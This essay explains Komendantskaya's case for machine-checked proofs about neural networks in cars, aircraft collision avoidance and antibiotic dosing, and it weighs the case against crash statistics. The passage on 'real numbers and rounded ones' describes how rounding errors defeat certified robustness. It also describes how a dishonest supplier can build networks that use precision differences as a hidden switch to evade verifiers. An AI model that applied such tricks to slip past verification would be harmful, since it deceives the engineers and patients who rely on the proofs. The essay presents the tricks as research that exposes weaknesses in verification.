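# Ekaterina Komendantskaya's case for formally verified AI in safety-critical systems

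## The argument: specify, train, verify, deploy

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets its specification for every input it may receive. A specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the system must or must not do. Researchers have decades of experience verifying conventional programs, which people write line by line and which divide into parts with a known purpose. A neural network has no such parts and is a function from one list of numbers to another. A training algorithm produces it by adjusting numerical weights, often millions of them, until the outputs fit a set of examples.

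Ekaterina Komendantskaya, a logician and professor of computer science at Heriot-Watt and Southampton universities, argues that a neural network in a car, a medical device or any other system that can do serious harm should come with a machine-checked proof. She founded Heriot-Watt's Lab for AI and Verification in 2019 and led the research project "AI Secure and Explainable by Construction". In October 2025 she presented her case to programming-language researchers in a keynote at the International Conference on Functional Programming. She explains her reasoning in a sole-authored invited paper with the same title as the keynote, *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025).

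### From fragile networks to proof

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Accurate neural networks still fail when their inputs change by tiny amounts.
2. The property they lack, robustness, concerns inputs that appear in no data set, so data alone cannot teach it.
3. Someone must therefore write the property down as a specification.
4. Tests cover some inputs, and only a proof covers all of them.
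5. So a network in a safety-critical system needs a written specification and a proof that the network meets it.

The evidence for fragility goes back to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can alter a network's classification. Komendantskaya's example of the danger is a car whose vision unit fails to recognise pedestrians. She then writes the missing property as a formula. Robustness of a network $f$ around an input $\hat{x}$ means that

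$$\|f(x) - f(\hat{x})\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - \hat{x}\| \le \epsilon$$

In words: whenever an input $x$ lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $\hat{x}$, the output moves by no more than $\delta$.

A single artificial neuron shows how this works. In *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, Komendantskaya, Kienitz and Kokke (2020) trained one on four examples, in which the output should be 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). It computes $-0.9 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and outputs 1 if the sum is zero or more, otherwise 0. With $\hat{x}$ = (1, 1), $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and $\delta$ = 0.5, each input can move by up to 0.1, and a drop in output from 1 to 0 breaks the property. The smallest sum in that region is exactly 0, at (0.9, 0.9), so the output is 1 throughout the region. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs. At $\epsilon$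 = 0.11 the property fails, because (0.89, 0.89) gives a sum of −0.01.

The second premise is too strong if taken literally, because four examples did produce this neuron, which has some robustness. But with −0.99 in place of −0.9, the neuron still gets all four examples right, while an input of (0.98, 0.98) now yields 0. Both neurons fit the data, so a good fit does not guarantee robustness. The argument needs only this weaker claim, and experiments with real networks support it.

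The weakest premise is that somebody can write the right specification. Komendantskaya raised this difficulty herself in a project on "the problem of the missing spec". According to the project summary, which Imperial College London hosts, the ideal distribution of data is usually unknown or unattainable, and it is hard to guarantee the absence of bugs without a clear specification.

How much this matters depends on the application. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose engineers could write down nine properties. One of them forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Nobody has a comparable specification for "this picture shows a pedestrian". Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) accept that their method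 is therefore not easy to apply to vision or language in *Vehicle*, their paper on the specification language that Komendantskaya's group and its partners built.

Robustness often serves as a substitute, and the Vehicle tutorial calls it the most popular general property to date. But it is limited, because a network that labels a pedestrian as a lamp post in every nearby image still satisfies the formula above. The argument is therefore strongest for controllers with a few physically meaningful inputs and much weaker for perception, where Szegedy's examples came from. The AISEC project's plan to turn policies into properties was one attempt to make more specifications available.

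### Specifying and training

Komendantskaya wants safety requirements to shape a system from the start, through specification, training, verification and deployment. She and her colleagues call this ideal safety "by construction". In a made-up example, a tank is 100 cm deep and a drain lowers the water by 2 cm a minute. Once a minute, a neural network sets a pump that can raise the water by at most 7 cm a minute. The specification could require the network's output to be at most 2 whenever the level is 90 cm or more.

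Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those in the examples. Property-driven training adds a penalty for breaking the specification. To get that penalty, one needs a rule for turning logic into arithmetic. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, set out several such rules, among them DL2, a system from the machine-learning literature. DL2 turns "$a$ is at most $b$" into $\max(a - b, 0)$. "Output at most $c$" therefore becomes

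$$\max(0,\ \text{output} - c)$$

With $c$ = 2, an output of 2.5 has a penalty of 0.5 and an output of 1.4 has none. "And" becomes a sum of penalties, and "or" becomes a product, which is zero when either side holds. Because the penalty shrinks gradually as the output falls, the training algorithm can follow its slope just as it follows that of the ordinary loss.

No algorithm can add up penalties for infinitely many inputs, so training handles the words "for every input" by searching for inputs with high penalties. Starting from an example, it repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the penalty, staying within the allowed range, and then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty on the worst input it has found. This search is called projected gradient descent, and security researchers also use it to attack trained networks.

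A low penalty after training does not prove that the network meets its specification. An output of 2.001 adds almost nothing to the penalty but still breaks the specification. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that DL2's theoretical guarantee applies only when the penalty is exactly zero, which never happens in practice. Even a penalty of zero would cover only the inputs tried during the search.

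Such a search can miss most failures. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, using penalties from four older "fuzzy" logics, so that the label would stay the same when every pixel changed by up to 0.2. The search found no breaking input for 92 to 95% of the test images, which made the networks look safe. Then they ran a solver that examines every input in the range. It proved the property for none of the images and left fewer than 1% undecided, so nearly every image had a breaking input within the range. This is probably partly because these penalties go flat once the network satisfies the property, which leaves the search no slope to follow.

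Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey of the University of Strathclyde are working on better penalties in a project on quantitative logic. The project is part of *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). With the logic from this project, the solver proved the property for 46% of the digits, but the figure varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments purely demonstrative.

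### Verifying, and what the 2022 study found

The solver in these experiments was Marabou, a program built for neural networks. It searches for an input that breaks the specification. In the tank example, that would be a level of at least 90 cm for which the network's output exceeds 2. If Marabou finds such an input, the engineer can examine a concrete failure. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved. It may also run out of time, because the problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case every known method becomes impractically slow as networks grow.

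Whether verification succeeds depends heavily on how strict the specification is. *Property-Driven Training*, a chapter of the Vehicle tutorial, reports results for a small clothing classifier checked on 500 images. At the smallest permitted change to the image, 82.6% pass. As the permitted change grows, the share falls to 29.8%, then 3.8%, then zero.

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, asked whether training could improve such figures, and for which kind of robustness. The study appeared at the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV) in 2022. It separates four definitions that other researchers had often run together:

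- Classification robustness: the correct class keeps the highest score.
- Strong classification robustness: the score of the correct class stays above a fixed threshold, here 0.52.
- Standard robustness: the output moves by at most $\delta$, as in the formula above.
- Lipschitz robustness: the output moves by at most $L$ times the distance that the input moved.

They used two sets of images, clothing and German traffic signs, with ten classes each. For each set they trained four networks with the same design, one for accuracy alone and three each with a DL2 penalty for one of the definitions. The networks were tiny, with 30 neurons in the first layer, so that Marabou could handle them. Inputs could change by up to $\epsilon$ = 0.1, and both $\delta$ and $L$ were 10. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images for which Marabou proved the property.

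| Trained for | Clothing: classification | Clothing: standard | Signs: classification | Signs: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification robustness | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard robustness | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

Networks trained on data alone almost never pass verification, which supports the second premise. Random testing would have hidden this. When the researchers sampled nearby inputs at random, they measured 100% for standard robustness and more than 98% for strong classification robustness. Training for the property to be verified helps a great deal, and training for a stronger property helps most. The loss in accuracy was small. In larger versions of the networks, with 100 neurons, Lipschitz training lowered accuracy on clothing from 88.2% to 86.6% and raised it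 slightly on signs.

Casadio and colleagues recommend training for Lipschitz robustness in order to verify standard robustness. With these settings, a Lipschitz-robust network's output may change by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1, while the check for standard robustness allowed a change of 10. Part of the gain may therefore come from training to a limit ten times tighter, whatever the definition. No network passed the Lipschitz check on any image. The value of a verification rate also depends on the property verified. People in a car need its network to classify traffic signs correctly, but Marabou could guarantee that the class stayed correct on only 4.5% of the traffic-sign images, even though it proved standard robustness on 97%.

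The researchers would still rather avoid the two classification definitions, and their reason has some merit. Suppose a blurred digit gets a score of 51% for "7", and a slight change to the image lowers it to 49%, so that the label becomes "9". Such a definition counts this as a failure, even though the network's output has barely changed and perhaps it should be unsure about such an image. If the score instead jumps from 51% to 91%, the label stays the same, so this doesn't count as a failure. The specification problem therefore arises even in what should be the easiest case.

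### A loop instead of a final exam

When a network fails verification, an engineer can't repair a line of code as they would in a conventional program. Komendantskaya and colleagues treat this as an advantage in their 2020 talk, whose slogan is "(Re-)Train your network correct". Many different networks fit the same data about equally well, and nobody has much reason to prefer one to another, so if one fails, the engineer may verify and deploy a different one. To get it, they can retrain the network with a penalty, shrink it, or replace its curved functions with straight-line pieces that a solver handles more easily.

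Verification thus becomes part of building the network, in a cycle Komendantskaya calls continuous verification. According to a summary of her project hosted by Imperial College London, the cycle may repeat indefinitely, especially when new data arrive. Each retraining produces a new network to which the old proof does not apply.

The loop is not guaranteed to succeed. Daggitt and colleagues say in the *Vehicle* paper that making training guarantee the specification is still an open problem. The cycle in the 2020 talk lets engineers change the constraints as well as the network, so they can also succeed by weakening the specification. Doing that alone takes the tutorial's clothing classifier from 0 to 82.6%. A verified network is only as reassuring as its final specification, so an outside assessor would need to see how the specification changed during the loop.

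### Deploying: one proof in two parts

A proof about a network is not yet a proof about a car or a tank. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the whole system as $W(S(N))$: a network $N$ inside conventional software $S$, which acts in a physical world $W$. To show that the system has a safety property $\Phi$, they choose a property $\psi$ of the network and prove two things:

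$$\psi(N) \quad \wedge \quad \forall f.\ \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(W(S(f)))$$

The left half states that this particular network has $\psi$, which the solver checks. The right half states that any controller $f$ with $\psi$ keeps the system safe. People prove this in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks the proofs they write.

In the tank, $\psi$ is the specification from before and $\Phi$ is "the tank never overflows". Suppose the water starts at 95 cm or lower. If the level is below 90 cm, it can rise by at most 5 cm in a minute (7 in, 2 out), so it stays below 95. If the level is 90 cm or more, it cannot rise, because the inflow is at most 2. The level is therefore still at 95 cm or lower after one minute, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute. This gives an infinite-horizon guarantee, meaning one that holds at all future times. The argument doesn't depend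 on the network's weights, so a retrained network needs only a new solver run.

The division also reflects what the tools can do. According to the *Vehicle* paper, the largest networks that anyone had verified purely inside a theorem prover had a few hundred neurons, while solvers had handled networks with up to millions of neurons. But solvers cannot reason about the surrounding software and physics. Other tools analyse network and environment together automatically, but according to Daggitt and colleagues, their guarantees usually cover only a fixed period. Samuel Teuber and colleagues had already used the two-part method to get guarantees with no time limit, but they joined the two halves by hand, on paper.

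Vehicle is a tool for making that connection. An engineer writes the specification once, and Vehicle translates it into a penalty for training, queries for Marabou, and code for a theorem prover. Without such a tool, the engineer has to write the property three times and trust that the versions agree. Vehicle also deals with the embedding gap, the difference between quantities with real-world meaning and the vectors a network computes on. For example, the tank's network might receive a level of 90 cm as 0.9. The engineer writes the specification in centimetres and states the conversion, and Vehicle produces the query about 0.9. The first version exported only to the prover Agda; the 2026 version adds Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The group has used Vehicle to complete two-part proofs for a simulated car in a crosswind and for a model of a medical device with a neural controller.

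The theorem prover accepts $\psi(N)$ as a fact from Vehicle without examining the network. Agda and Rocq can detect whether the network file has changed since verification by checking its digital fingerprint. An error in Vehicle or in the solver could therefore end up in the finished theorem. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge this risk for Vehicle's compiler, but argue that it is low because the language is so small.

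Komendantskaya calls the goal "proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code". Proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s, is code that comes with a proof of its correctness, and "neuro-symbolic" refers to programs that mix neural networks with conventional code. In her 2025 paper, she splits the proof into three lemmas. The first is that the network has the property specified for it. The second, which covers the embedding gap, is that any network with that property, combined with the conversions to and from real-world quantities, has the property the engineer stated. The third is that any component with the engineer's property makes the whole program safe.

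In the programming-language paper, Cordeiro, Komendantskaya and nine colleagues say that the tools for this are incomplete. They list five features that a full toolchain needs: a specification language with a rigorous meaning, support for the embedding gap, support for the implementation gap (the difference between the idealised network that is verified and the program that runs on the device), proof certificates that let a simpler program recheck the solver's reasoning, and support for property-driven training. They compared eight tools and found none with all five. $\alpha\beta$-CROWN, a top performer in the field's annual competition, had none of them. Vehicle had three, lacking proof certificates and support for the implementation gap.

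## The self-driving car

In April 2021 Komendantskaya, Luca Arnaboldi and Matthew Daggitt made this case in *Perfecting self-driving cars*, an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for non-specialists. A car that recognises pedestrians and stops for them 99% of the time would please researchers in a lab, they wrote, but it is "a killing machine in the real world". At that rate, a car that met 20 people crossing the road each day would hit one about every five days.

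Their remedy is modelled on the highway code. Engineers would break down each rule, teach neural networks to follow it, and then prove that the networks obey it in all circumstances. They call this verification the "final roadblock" to trustworthy self-driving cars. They also see a problem with the words "must never", because rules can conflict. For instance, a car may have to cross a solid white line to avoid a child, so a proof that it never crosses the line would verify the wrong behaviour.

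The article mentions two real systems, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian and a set of neural networks that keep aircraft apart. Both support the case for formal verification less well than they first seem to.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's test car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 45 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

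| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
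| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's movement partly from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. So it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was walking across the road. According to the NTSB, the design also "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, a feature Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, even the hardest braking the design allowed could not prevent a collision. The design did not allow emergency braking just to make a collision less severe, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

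The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop.

Whether a proof would have helped depends on the specification. A more robust classifier might have labelled the pedestrian more consistently, but even when the label "vehicle" persisted, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. A proof that the software met Uber's own design would have been worse than useless, because that design included withholding the brakes.

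A broader rule, that the car must brake in time for anything it has detected moving towards its lane, could have exposed the danger. An attempt to prove this would have failed, and the failure would have led engineers to the discarded positions and the one-second delay. Both faults were in rules that people had written, so engineers could have found them without a neural network solver. But someone would have had to write the specification, which is difficult here too. If the rule is too strict, the car brakes hard for false alarms, which Uber was trying to avoid.

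The NTSB named a human failure as the probable cause of the crash. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The investigators also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and found that Uber had deactivated Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. A theorem about a neural network would not cover any of these failures. Komendantskaya and her co-authors mention the woman's death to show that the public judges driverless cars more strictly than human drivers, and they do not claim that a proof would have saved her.

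### What researchers proved about aircraft

The article's success story is a neural collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The article reports that researchers have verified that the system will always respond correctly, whatever horizontal and vertical manoeuvres the aircraft make. It doesn't name the system, but the description resembles ACAS Xu. The best-known proofs about ACAS Xu are in *Reluplex* (2017), the paper on a solver that preceded Marabou.

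ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or tells it that it is clear of conflict. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and 45 small networks replaced the table with less than 3 megabytes. The 2017 study tested ten properties, one more than Cordeiro and colleagues count:

- Six held on every network tested, though for four of the six that meant a single network.
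- One held on 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four others.
- One involved a single network, and the solver ran out of time on it.
- Two failed. The researchers judged one of these failures acceptable and planned to correct the other by retraining.

This was a considerable achievement for 2017, but it falls well short of "always".

A deeper problem is that each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment, while a collision depends on a series of turns and on how the aircraft move between them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the aircraft stay apart. They assumed easy conditions for the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed its advice at once, and an intruder (the other aircraft) that flew straight at constant speed.

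They started from every possible near-collision, meaning two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. For each one, they worked backwards one second at a time through all the situations that could have led to it. If they ran out of earlier situations, that near-collision could not happen. If they reached a point more than 60,760 feet away, where the system switches on, they had found a route to a near-collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks, then replayed any dangerous route on the original system, without rounding.

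Dangerous routes usually turned up in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the system ordered a turn that took it back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the version with rounded inputs, and only for restricted speeds. One proof covered speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft, and another covered one pair of fixed speeds, 200 feet per second for its own aircraft and 185 for the intruder. They found a near-collision in the original system when its own aircraft was flying at 964 feet per second.

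The Conversation article came out before this result, but its claim was already too strong in 2021. An earlier proof had accounted for motion in a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. Bak and Tran knew of no earlier method that gave guarantees when all the operating conditions varied. Their work does support Komendantskaya's later emphasis on the two-part proof, in which a property of the network matters only if it makes the whole system safe.

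### A car in a crosswind

The car her group verified is far simpler than Uber's. It travels along a straight road 6 metres wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. Boyer, Green and Moore solved this problem in 1990 for a conventional controller, and Daggitt and colleagues replaced that controller with a neural network.

At each step the wind speed shifts by at most 1. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. The network $f$ receives the current reading $x$ and the previous reading $y$, and its output is a change in the car's sideways velocity. It must satisfy

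$$|f(x, y) + 2x - y| < 1.25 \quad \text{whenever } |x| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |y| \le 3.25$$

The expression $2x - y$ is a forecast. The car has just moved sideways by $x - y$, and if it does so again it will be at $x + (x - y)$. The network has to cancel this forecast to within 1.25 metres. Suppose that $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, so that the car is a metre from the centre and drifting outwards. The forecast is 1.5, and the specification becomes

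$$-1.25 < f(1, 0.5) + 1.5 < 1.25, \quad \text{so} \quad -2.75 < f(1, 0.5) < -0.25$$

Every allowed output steers the car back towards the centre. An output of 0, which means no correction, breaks the specification.

To see why this keeps the car on the road for ever, let $p_n$ be its true position at step $n$ and $e_n$ the sensor's error. In the model, the car repeats its last sideways movement, altered by the shift in the wind, $d$, and by the network's correction:

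$$p_{n+1} = p_n + (p_n - p_{n-1}) + d + f(x, y)$$

Now write $r$ for $f(x, y) + 2x - y$, which the specification keeps below 1.25 in size. The readings are $x = p_n + e_n$ and $y = p_{n-1} + e_{n-1}$. After substitution the old positions cancel, leaving

$$p_{n+1} = d + r - 2e_n + e_{n-1}$$

The four terms are at most 1, less than 1.25, at most 0.5 and at most 0.25 in size. Their sum is less than 3, so the car is still on the road. Its next sensor reading is then below 3.25, so the specification also applies at the next step, and the same argument can be repeated. Therefore, if the car starts at rest in the centre of the road in still air, it never leaves the road.

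Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in all four theorem provers that Vehicle supports. This suggests that engineers can use the method with whichever prover suits the rest of their system, but it doesn't extend what the theorem covers.

The theorem covers little of driving. The model has no cameras, pedestrians, other traffic, bends or junctions. Time moves in steps, although the researchers accept that continuous motion would be more realistic. In the earlier *Vehicle* paper, Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy scenario, chosen largely because it fits in a paper. They see the larger challenge as designing cars with verifiable safety-critical behaviour while still letting the networks serve other goals, such as reaching a destination.

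The proof also has no margin for a larger sensor error. If the error can reach 0.3 instead of 0.25, the worst case rises to 3.15 metres and the proof no longer works. In a real car, that bound would often apply to a camera and the network interpreting its images. Nobody has a good specification for that part of the system, and a car proven to stay in its lane could still have hit the woman in Tempe.

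### Real numbers and rounded ones

Even within its small model, the crosswind theorem assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic on real numbers, because Marabou's queries treat it that way. A computer rounds the result of each operation, and this difference is the implementation gap. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give a simple example in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In the common 32-bit format, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0 because the format has too few digits to keep the 1, while in the 64-bit format it comes out as 1. The order of operations also matters, so two devices can run the same network and get different results.

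Cordeiro and colleagues list further causes, such as chips that run operations in parallel and software that switches algorithms depending on the workload. They cite a study of a whole image-recognition pipeline, from camera noise to final label, in which accuracy differed by 6%.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a network violate a property that a verifier has proved. They dimmed an image until the verifier only just certified that no small change could alter its label. Then they took the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and randomly adjusted the pixels by less than a millionth of their range until rounding errors changed the network's answer. They found such images for several standard ways of running a network, all within the region the verifier had certified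 as safe.

These failures lie at the edge of what the verifier accepts, so the problem looks manageable for an honest supplier and a small controller. Rounding would probably change the crosswind network's output by much less than a millimetre. An engineer could check the network against 1.249 instead of 1.25 and keep the difference as a margin. But this is a proof only if somebody has also proved how large the rounding error can become.

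A dishonest supplier is harder to guard against. Szász and colleagues built networks that change their behaviour depending on the precision or order of a device's calculations. A sum that gives 0 on one machine and 1 on another can serve as a hidden switch. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable, and verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the car still runs the network with rounding. They suggest using fixed-point arithmetic, since its rounding error has a known limit.

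One could instead verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes an attempt to do this by translating networks into plain C code and running general-purpose software verifiers on it. Half of the verifiers returned a significant number of wrong verdicts. The researchers published their test problems, which have since helped the developers of most leading verifiers remove many or all of these errors, but they believe that certifying a whole implementation is still a long way off. *TorchLean* (2026), on formalising networks in the theorem prover Lean, also warns that people may prove a property of one object while the deployed system runs another. Vehicle has the same weakness because its specifications assume real numbers.

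### Proofs and driving records

The main alternative to proving that a car is safe is to let it drive and count the crashes. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo now carry paying passengers without a driver, and they defend their safety largely by comparing their crash rates per million miles with those of human drivers. So verification was not the last obstacle to putting driverless cars on the road. At most it is an obstacle to trusting them, though a good driving record is also a reason to trust them.

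The strength of this reason depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Uber, for example, tested its cars in Tempe only on mapped roads, at no more than 45 mph, and never on highways or in heavy rain or snow. A fair comparison would need human drivers on similar roads in similar conditions. It would also need the same definition of a crash, because people often don't report minor ones.

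Rare events are also hard to measure through driving. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is about $e^{-\lambda n}$, which falls below 5% once $\lambda n$ reaches 3. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower. Minor crashes are much more common, so evidence about them builds up sooner. But after a major software update, it is unclear how many of the old miles still count, whereas a retrained crosswind controller needs only a new run of the solver.

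*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial by other researchers, argues, as Komendantskaya does, that neural controllers in safety-critical settings need guarantees that testing alone cannot provide. The aircraft work is good evidence for this. Bak and Tran also ran random simulations, in batches of 1.5 million. When the two aircraft started at different heights and were closing vertically, a batch produced 0.07 near-collisions on average, or about one in 21 million encounters. When they started at the same height, a batch produced about 17, but across 150 million simulations, none of these near-collisions occurred with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second. The backward search found one at 882 feet per second, so anyone relying on the simulations could have wrongly concluded that faster aircraft were safe.

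There is a strong case for judging self-driving cars by their crash statistics. A failure this rare may matter little, particularly if the alternative is a human driver who crashes more often. If robotaxis have fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers, they save lives with or without a formal proof. Crash rates also cover the whole vehicle, including its cameras, its rounding errors and its encounters with people who cross in unexpected places, none of which the crosswind theorem covers. But an average can hide a fault that every car in a fleet shares and that appears only in unusual conditions. A proof or a failed proof can reveal such a fault before anyone is hurt.

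The proof depends on statistics, because someone has to measure a real sensor to justify the 0.25 bound on its error. Daggitt and colleagues describe work on statistical guarantees for neural sensors as complementary to their own. If measurements showed that the error stays within the bound 99.99% of the time, a sensor taking ten readings a second would still exceed it about every 17 minutes. From the first such reading, the theorem would no longer guarantee that the car stays on the road.

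## The antibiotic dosing controller

Vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, is hard to dose because there is only a narrow range between too little, which may fail to cure the patient, and too much, which can damage the kidneys. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) cite a hospital study in which the drug damaged the kidneys of 31.7% of patients. They wanted to know whether a neural network could choose the doses while a proof guaranteed that the drug never reached a toxic level.

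Komendantskaya is one of the paper's ten authors. She also worked on a companion version of the proof, which Daggitt and colleagues published in the paper that includes the crosswind car. In both versions, a network calculates the next dose from the concentration of the drug in the patient's blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The theorem states that the modelled concentration never exceeds a chosen limit, however long the treatment lasts. The patients are simulated, and the device exists only in software.

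### The largest safe dose

The proof uses a standard simplification, the one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed container. A swallowed dose $D$ passes into the blood at a rate set by an absorption constant $k_a$, and the body clears it at a rate set by an elimination constant $k_e$. If the container has volume $V$, the concentration $t$ hours after the dose is

$$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

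Take some illustrative constants: absorption of 1.0 per hour, elimination of 0.1 per hour and a volume of 50 litres. The concentration rises while absorption outpaces elimination, and then it falls. It peaks when its slope is zero, at

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(k_a/k_e)}{k_a - k_e} = \frac{\ln 10}{0.9} \approx 2.6 \text{ hours}$$

By then, each milligram of the dose has raised the concentration by about 0.015485 mg/L.

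The property $\psi$ that the network $f$ must satisfy is

$$c + C(f(c),\,t^*) \le C_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C_{\text{safe}}$$

The current concentration plus the new dose's peak must stay within the limit. If the limit is 20 mg/L and the patient is at 12 mg/L, the new dose may add at most 8 mg/L, so it can be at most 8 / 0.015485, or about 517 mg.

This rule is cautious because it adds the new dose's peak to the present level as if none of the old drug would leave the body before that peak. In the model, the level of the old drug keeps falling while the new dose takes effect, so after 517 mg the total peaks at about 17.7 mg/L, not 20.

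### From one dose to all later ones

Patients get many doses whose effects overlap, so the model adds up the concentrations from all the doses given so far. This sum is exact because the model makes the amount of drug cleared per hour proportional to its concentration. Both papers call the sum an overestimate, on the grounds that the body clears a drug faster when there is more of it, but the model already includes that effect. The proof is still valid, but the sum doesn't provide the extra margin that an overestimate would.

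The proof is by induction over doses and also assumes that the time between doses is at least $t^*$. When a dose is due, every earlier dose has therefore passed its peak, so their combined contribution can only fall from the current level $c$. The new dose adds at most its own peak, and $\psi$ keeps the total within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. In the example, the level has dropped to about 7.1 mg/L after 12 hours, and the largest safe dose is now about 835 mg. If doses came every hour, the argument would fail because the drug levels from earlier doses would still be rising.

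Marabou can handle only linear properties, so it checks $\psi$, and Rocq handles the exponential curves, the peak and the endless sequence of doses. $\psi$ is linear once the patient's constants are fixed, because it only multiplies the network's output by a number. The exponentials in $\psi$ are usually irrational numbers, which Vehicle cannot represent, so the engineer supplies upper and lower bounds for them and Rocq checks the bounds. The safe bound depends on whether absorption or elimination is faster. The prose of *Vancomycert* swaps the signs of these two cases, but the specification has them right.

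The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. It required a new theorem about the derivative of the larger of two functions, and that theorem is now part of Rocq's main analysis library. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in any general-purpose theorem prover that a neural controller keeps a continuously changing system safe for all time.

### What the solver checked

The network is small, with five inputs, two layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and one output. Sirman and colleagues trained it on 50 simulated patients, each followed for 24 days with a dosing decision every 12 hours, which gives about 2,400 examples. A hand-written rule chose the doses in these examples, and the network learned to imitate that rule. The team did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, because they wanted only to show that some network could meet the specification.

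The two papers give different accounts of how such a network was trained. Daggitt and colleagues say they trained it with the specification, using Vehicle's property-driven training. *Vancomycert* describes ordinary training on the examples and says that property-driven training is outside its scope, although its discussion of limitations suggests that Vehicle played a part in training. Neither paper compares the two methods on this task, so the case study provides no evidence that property-driven training was necessary.

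Each Marabou run also covers only one set of patient constants, though the phrase "for each specific patient" in the abstract of *Vancomycert* might suggest more. The Rocq proof holds for any positive constants, provided that $k_a$ and $k_e$ differ, but Marabou needs specific numbers. The command printed in the companion paper sets $k_a$ to 3.5 and $k_e$ to 4.5. A patient with other constants needs another run, which may fail because the network does not receive these constants as inputs. If a patient's volume were 30 litres instead of 50, for example, the largest safe dose at 12 mg/L would fall from 517 to 310 mg. A network that received the same five inputs for both patients would give them the same dose, and a dose of 450 mg would be safe only for the patient with the larger volume.

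To prove "at most 20", Marabou would have to search for a case of "more than 20", which is a strict inequality, and it does not support those. The researchers therefore proved "less than 20" instead. But that cannot hold for a patient who is already at 20, because the network's output is always slightly positive. So they split the property in two. Up to 99% of the limit, the strict version of $\psi$ must hold. Above that, the dose must be smaller than a tiny amount that they treat as zero, and a real pump would have to treat it as zero too.

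### From the model to a patient

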